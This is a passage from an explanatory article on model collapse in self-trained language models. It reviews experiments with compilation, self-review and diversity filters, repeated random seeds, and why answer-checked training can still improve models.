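The fourth model, Code Llama-7B, degraded less. Its HumanEval+ score fell from 28.7% to 17.1% with the compilation filter and to 13.4% with no filter. On MBPP+, its score fell further with the compilation filter (from 38.8% to 9.0%) than with no filter (to 21.4%). On LiveCodeBench, a harder set, Qwen's score fell from 23.8% to below 1% regardless of the filter. Song and colleagues conclude that no single filter prevented collapse in every model family.

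The differences between filters are much less certain than the overall decline. HumanEval+ has 164 problems, so SantaCoder's scores of 10.4% and 7.3% mean it solved 17 and 12 problems. (Song and colleagues report sampling 200 answers per problem, but the round-by-round scores all match whole numbers of solved problems, as if the model had given one answer to each.) Song and colleagues also reversed some of the compilation filter's decisions at random. On HumanEval, which has fewer unit tests than HumanEval+, the model kept 23% of its starting score with no reversals, 4% with 5% of the decisions reversed, and 26% with 20% reversed. Chance seems the most likely explanation for that pattern.

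None of the filters checks whether a program does what the prompt asks. In Qwen's fifth round, 89.8% of programs passed the compilation filter. Even if every rejected program was wrong, removing them could raise the share of correct targets by only about a relative 11%.

The decline may also have a cause other than the one in the variance calculation, which predicts a slow loss. SantaCoder's unfiltered HumanEval+ score dropped from 17.1% to 9.2% in the first round alone. Replacing 5% of the training programs with fresh verified ones did not help, although that share of real data would have stopped the decline in the normal example. The training itself may have caused some of the decline. SantaCoder's training loss was about 0.05, which corresponds to a typical probability of 95% for each target token, so it had probably come close to memorising its targets. The experiment had no control run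 on human-written programs with the same settings, which would have shown how much of the decline came from the model-written text.

### When a filter stops filtering

Song and colleagues also prove a theorem about filters that rely on the model itself. Let r(x, y) be the probability that the filter accepts answer y to prompt x. As in ReST-EM, the accepted answers have the distribution p(y | x) · r(x, y), divided by the overall acceptance rate. If r has the same value κ for every answer the model is likely to write, the overall rate is also κ, so the two cancel, leaving p(y | x). The filter may reject most answers, but the model trains on the same distribution as it would with no filter.

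This holds for any filter. Self-review raises a further worry, because a model trained on answers it approves may end up writing only answers it approves equally. The theorem doesn't prove that this will happen, and the code experiment gives little evidence that it did. The own-verdict filter always kept the top quarter, so its pass rate would not have risen even if the model had become more lenient. It also gave the best HumanEval+ score for three of the four models, whereas a filter that had stopped working should have given the same score as no filter.

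A second result covers a model whose judgement stays close to an outside reviewer's. If their probabilities of accepting any given answer never differ by more than ε, and the reviewer accepts at least a share z of the model's answers, then the distributions of answers they accept differ by at most 2ε/z, on a scale where 2 means no overlap. With ε = 0.05, this limit is 0.2 when the reviewer accepts half the answers and 1 when it accepts a tenth, so the same small errors in judgement can do more harm as good answers become rarer.

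### A filter for variety

Mitchell's experiment shows more clearly how a model-based filter can lose its effect. He trained Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct on its own essays and articles for six rounds, each time choosing 40 of 80 documents. One filter kept the documents with the highest average prediction entropy, where the model had been least certain of the next token. This should favour unusual text. But after one round the standard deviation of the scores fell from 2.17 to 0.13, and the filter's selections were almost random. Even before training, the scores had mostly reflected how familiar the model was with the topic.

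The other filter used only the text. For each position i in a document of n words, it finds the length Λᵢ of the shortest sequence starting there that has not appeared earlier. The score is

H = n log₂ n / (Λ₁ + Λ₂ + … + Λₙ)

In "the cat sat the cat ran", the lengths are 1, 1, 1, 3, 2 and 1. The fourth length is 3 because "the cat" has appeared before but "the cat ran" has not. The score is 6 × 2.585 / 9 = 1.72 bits per word, while six different words would score 2.585. Repeated phrases lower the score, and the filter keeps the highest-scoring documents.

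| After six rounds, compared with no filter | Model-based filter | Text-only filter |
|---|---|---|
| Distinct three-word sequences | +7% | +42% |
| Vocabulary | +4% | +30% |
| Repeated four-word sequences | −3% | −19% |

All three differences were significant for the text-only filter, but none were for the model-based one. The advantage also held against a filter that directly counted repeated four-word sequences. That filter had no measurable benefit.

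The text-only filter preserved the property it selected for, but the more varied text did not make a more capable model. On HellaSwag, a test of choosing the most plausible continuation, accuracy fell from 72.9% to about 65% in every condition, with most of the drop in the first round. Scores on MMLU and GSM8K did not fall significantly in any condition, and they also did not differ between conditions.

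### Decline in general text

Collapse can be much milder than in the code experiment. In *Demystifying Mixed Outcomes of Self-Training*, Nakamura, Kiyomaru and colleagues (2026) trained the 7- and 13-billion-parameter OLMo-2 models on a billion tokens of their own text in each of three rounds. When the models generated text without a prompt, the average score on six benchmarks fell from 59.9 to 58.6 for the smaller model and from 65.3 to 63.6 for the larger one. Perplexity on the original training corpus mostly worsened too, although the larger model's improved from 9.61 to 9.32 in the first round. For the smaller model, a single round of training on text selected by perplexity gave average scores of 59.5 to 59.9, no higher than its starting score.

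This study included the control that the code experiment lacked. With the same settings, training on a billion tokens from the corpus for OLMo-2's second training stage raised the smaller model's average score to 60.6 and left the larger model's unchanged at 65.3. The small losses therefore came from the model-written text. Nakamura and colleagues found no consistent link between the diversity of that text and the losses, and think poor quality is a more likely cause.

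A single measure of diversity can miss much of what changes. Liu (2026), in *Self-Training Doesn't Flatten Language*, trained five models of up to 2.8 billion parameters for ten unfiltered rounds and tracked 17 features of their writing. In GPT-2's text, connectives such as "however" became 126% more frequent and hedges such as "perhaps" 44% more frequent. Question marks fell by 92%, passives by 56% and subjunctives by 53%. Yet the usual measures would have made the text look richer, because they showed longer words, more varied vocabulary and deeper sentence structures.

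Liu proposes that features requiring more nested grammar disappear faster. Across the five models, this grammatical depth predicted the changes better than frequency did, with rank correlations of 0.54 and 0.23. But the depth ratings are debatable, since they place irregular past-tense verbs a level deeper than regular ones and parentheses two levels deeper than dashes. Results also varied between models. Parentheses fell by 57% in GPT-2 and rose by 723% in Pythia-1.4B. The evidence that some features grow while others vanish is stronger than the evidence for Liu's explanation.

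### The same random numbers every round

Some rapid collapses may come from how the software sets the random seed. Liu and Han (2026), in *Break Step*, trained StableLM-2-1.6B on its own text for three rounds and measured the share of four-word sequences that were unique. The share fell from 98% to 15% when every prompt in every round used the same seed. It ended at 95% when the seed changed between rounds, and stayed above 99% when each prompt had its own seed.

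A shared seed gives every prompt the same random draws, which favour the same words at the same positions. Training makes those words more likely, and the next round's identical draws favour them again. In the normal-distribution example, the mean fitted to 100 numbers is typically off by 0.1 standard deviations. Over ten rounds, independent errors of that size partly cancel and typically add up to about 0.3 standard deviations, but the same error repeated ten times adds up to 1 standard deviation.

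Seven models lost variety quickly with a repeated seed but kept it with separate seeds. Even with separate seeds, five of eight models drifted slowly and the other three became incoherent. One of those three wrote loops of brackets and punctuation while its diversity score stayed high. Liu and Han found signs of a repeated seed in the released data of one published collapse study, but did not establish how many other reports of fast collapse are affected by repeated seeds.

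### Why answer-checked training can still improve a model

These results are consistent with the gains from answer-checked training, because the experiments differ in several ways. In the main runs below, humans wrote none of the training targets.

| Experiment | What the filter checks | Rounds | Each round starts from | Ability afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ReST-EM on MATH | The answer, against a key | 3 | The original model | Better |
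| Song and colleagues | Syntax, style or the model's own scores | 5 | The previous model | Much worse |
| Nakamura and colleagues | Nothing, in the repeated runs | 3 | The previous model | Slightly worse |
| Mitchell | Variety | 6 | The previous model | Worse on one of three tests |

The strength of the check probably matters most. Suppose that a filter accepts right answers with probability a and wrong ones with probability b, and that everything else in a round, such as sampling error and forgetting, multiplies the odds of a right answer by d. Each round then changes the odds like this:

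new odds = old odds × (a/b) × d

The model improves only if (a/b) × d is above 1. If d is 0.7, a figure invented for illustration, a filter that accepts every right program and 88% of wrong ones multiplies the odds by about 0.8 each round, which leaves about a third of the original odds after five rounds. With the same d, a filter that accepts every right program but only 10% of wrong ones multiplies the odds by 7 each round.

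Zhang's experiment with step checking shows the same contrast within one model, whose accuracy on GSM8K fell over five rounds without a filter and rose with one. The answer key also adds human information every round, even when people write none of the targets. Nakamura and colleagues suspect that reported self-improvement depends on what people build into the process, although they did not test such a process themselves.

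A correctness check accepts all correct answers equally, so it doesn't preserve variety among them, and the theorem about constant acceptance applies within that group. If one valid method accounts for 1% of a model's correct solutions and training keeps ten solutions to a problem, the method will be missing from those ten about 90% of the time. Accuracy can therefore rise while unusual methods disappear, which may partly explain why some trained models fall behind their base models when both get many attempts.

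A gain over a few rounds is weak evidence about what would happen over many. At a loss of 1% a round, three rounds would leave 97% of the variance, a change that few benchmarks would reveal. ReST-EM's results on APPS had already declined after the second round, but majority-vote training improved models for hundreds of steps before it failed.

Restarting from the original model is only a partial remedy. In the normal-distribution example, each fit starts from scratch, but the variance still shrinks because the loss is in the data. For StableLM-2-1.6B, Liu and Han found similar diversity and perplexity whether each round started from the original weights or the previous ones. Restarting can still keep damage to the weights from building up, which might have helped the code models.

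Theory supports the use of human-written data more strongly than these experiments do. In theory, keeping the original data or adding a fixed share of fresh data prevents the loss of variance, but the 5% of verified programs did not stop the code model from degrading. Although human data can restore patterns that sampling has lost, it can't do much about thousands of wrong programs in the rest of the training set.

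### Knowing which data a model wrote

Developers can keep the original human data, or a fixed share of it, only if they can identify it. Song and colleagues point out that programmers now add AI-written code to the public repositories that developers collect training data from. If a developer reserves 10% of a training set for human code and an AI assistant wrote half of that code, only 5% of the set is human code. Inspecting the text may not reveal the mistake, since Liu's results suggest that model-written text can score higher than human text on common measures of complexity.

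A label that only separates human text from model text would not show how many rounds of training produced the text. GPT-4o preferred the original corpus to the smaller OLMo-2 model's unprompted text 86% of the time after one round of training and 98% after three. Sampling settings also matter, because a repeated seed can put the same phrase into thousands of documents that look independent.

Mitchell's text-only filter needs no such records, but it preserved only variety. An outside verifier can protect correctness, but developers then need to know which verifier they used. Mitchell reports that Yi and colleagues (2025) showed that repeated training on verified data eventually converges on what the verifier favours, which matches the true distribution only if the verifier is perfect.
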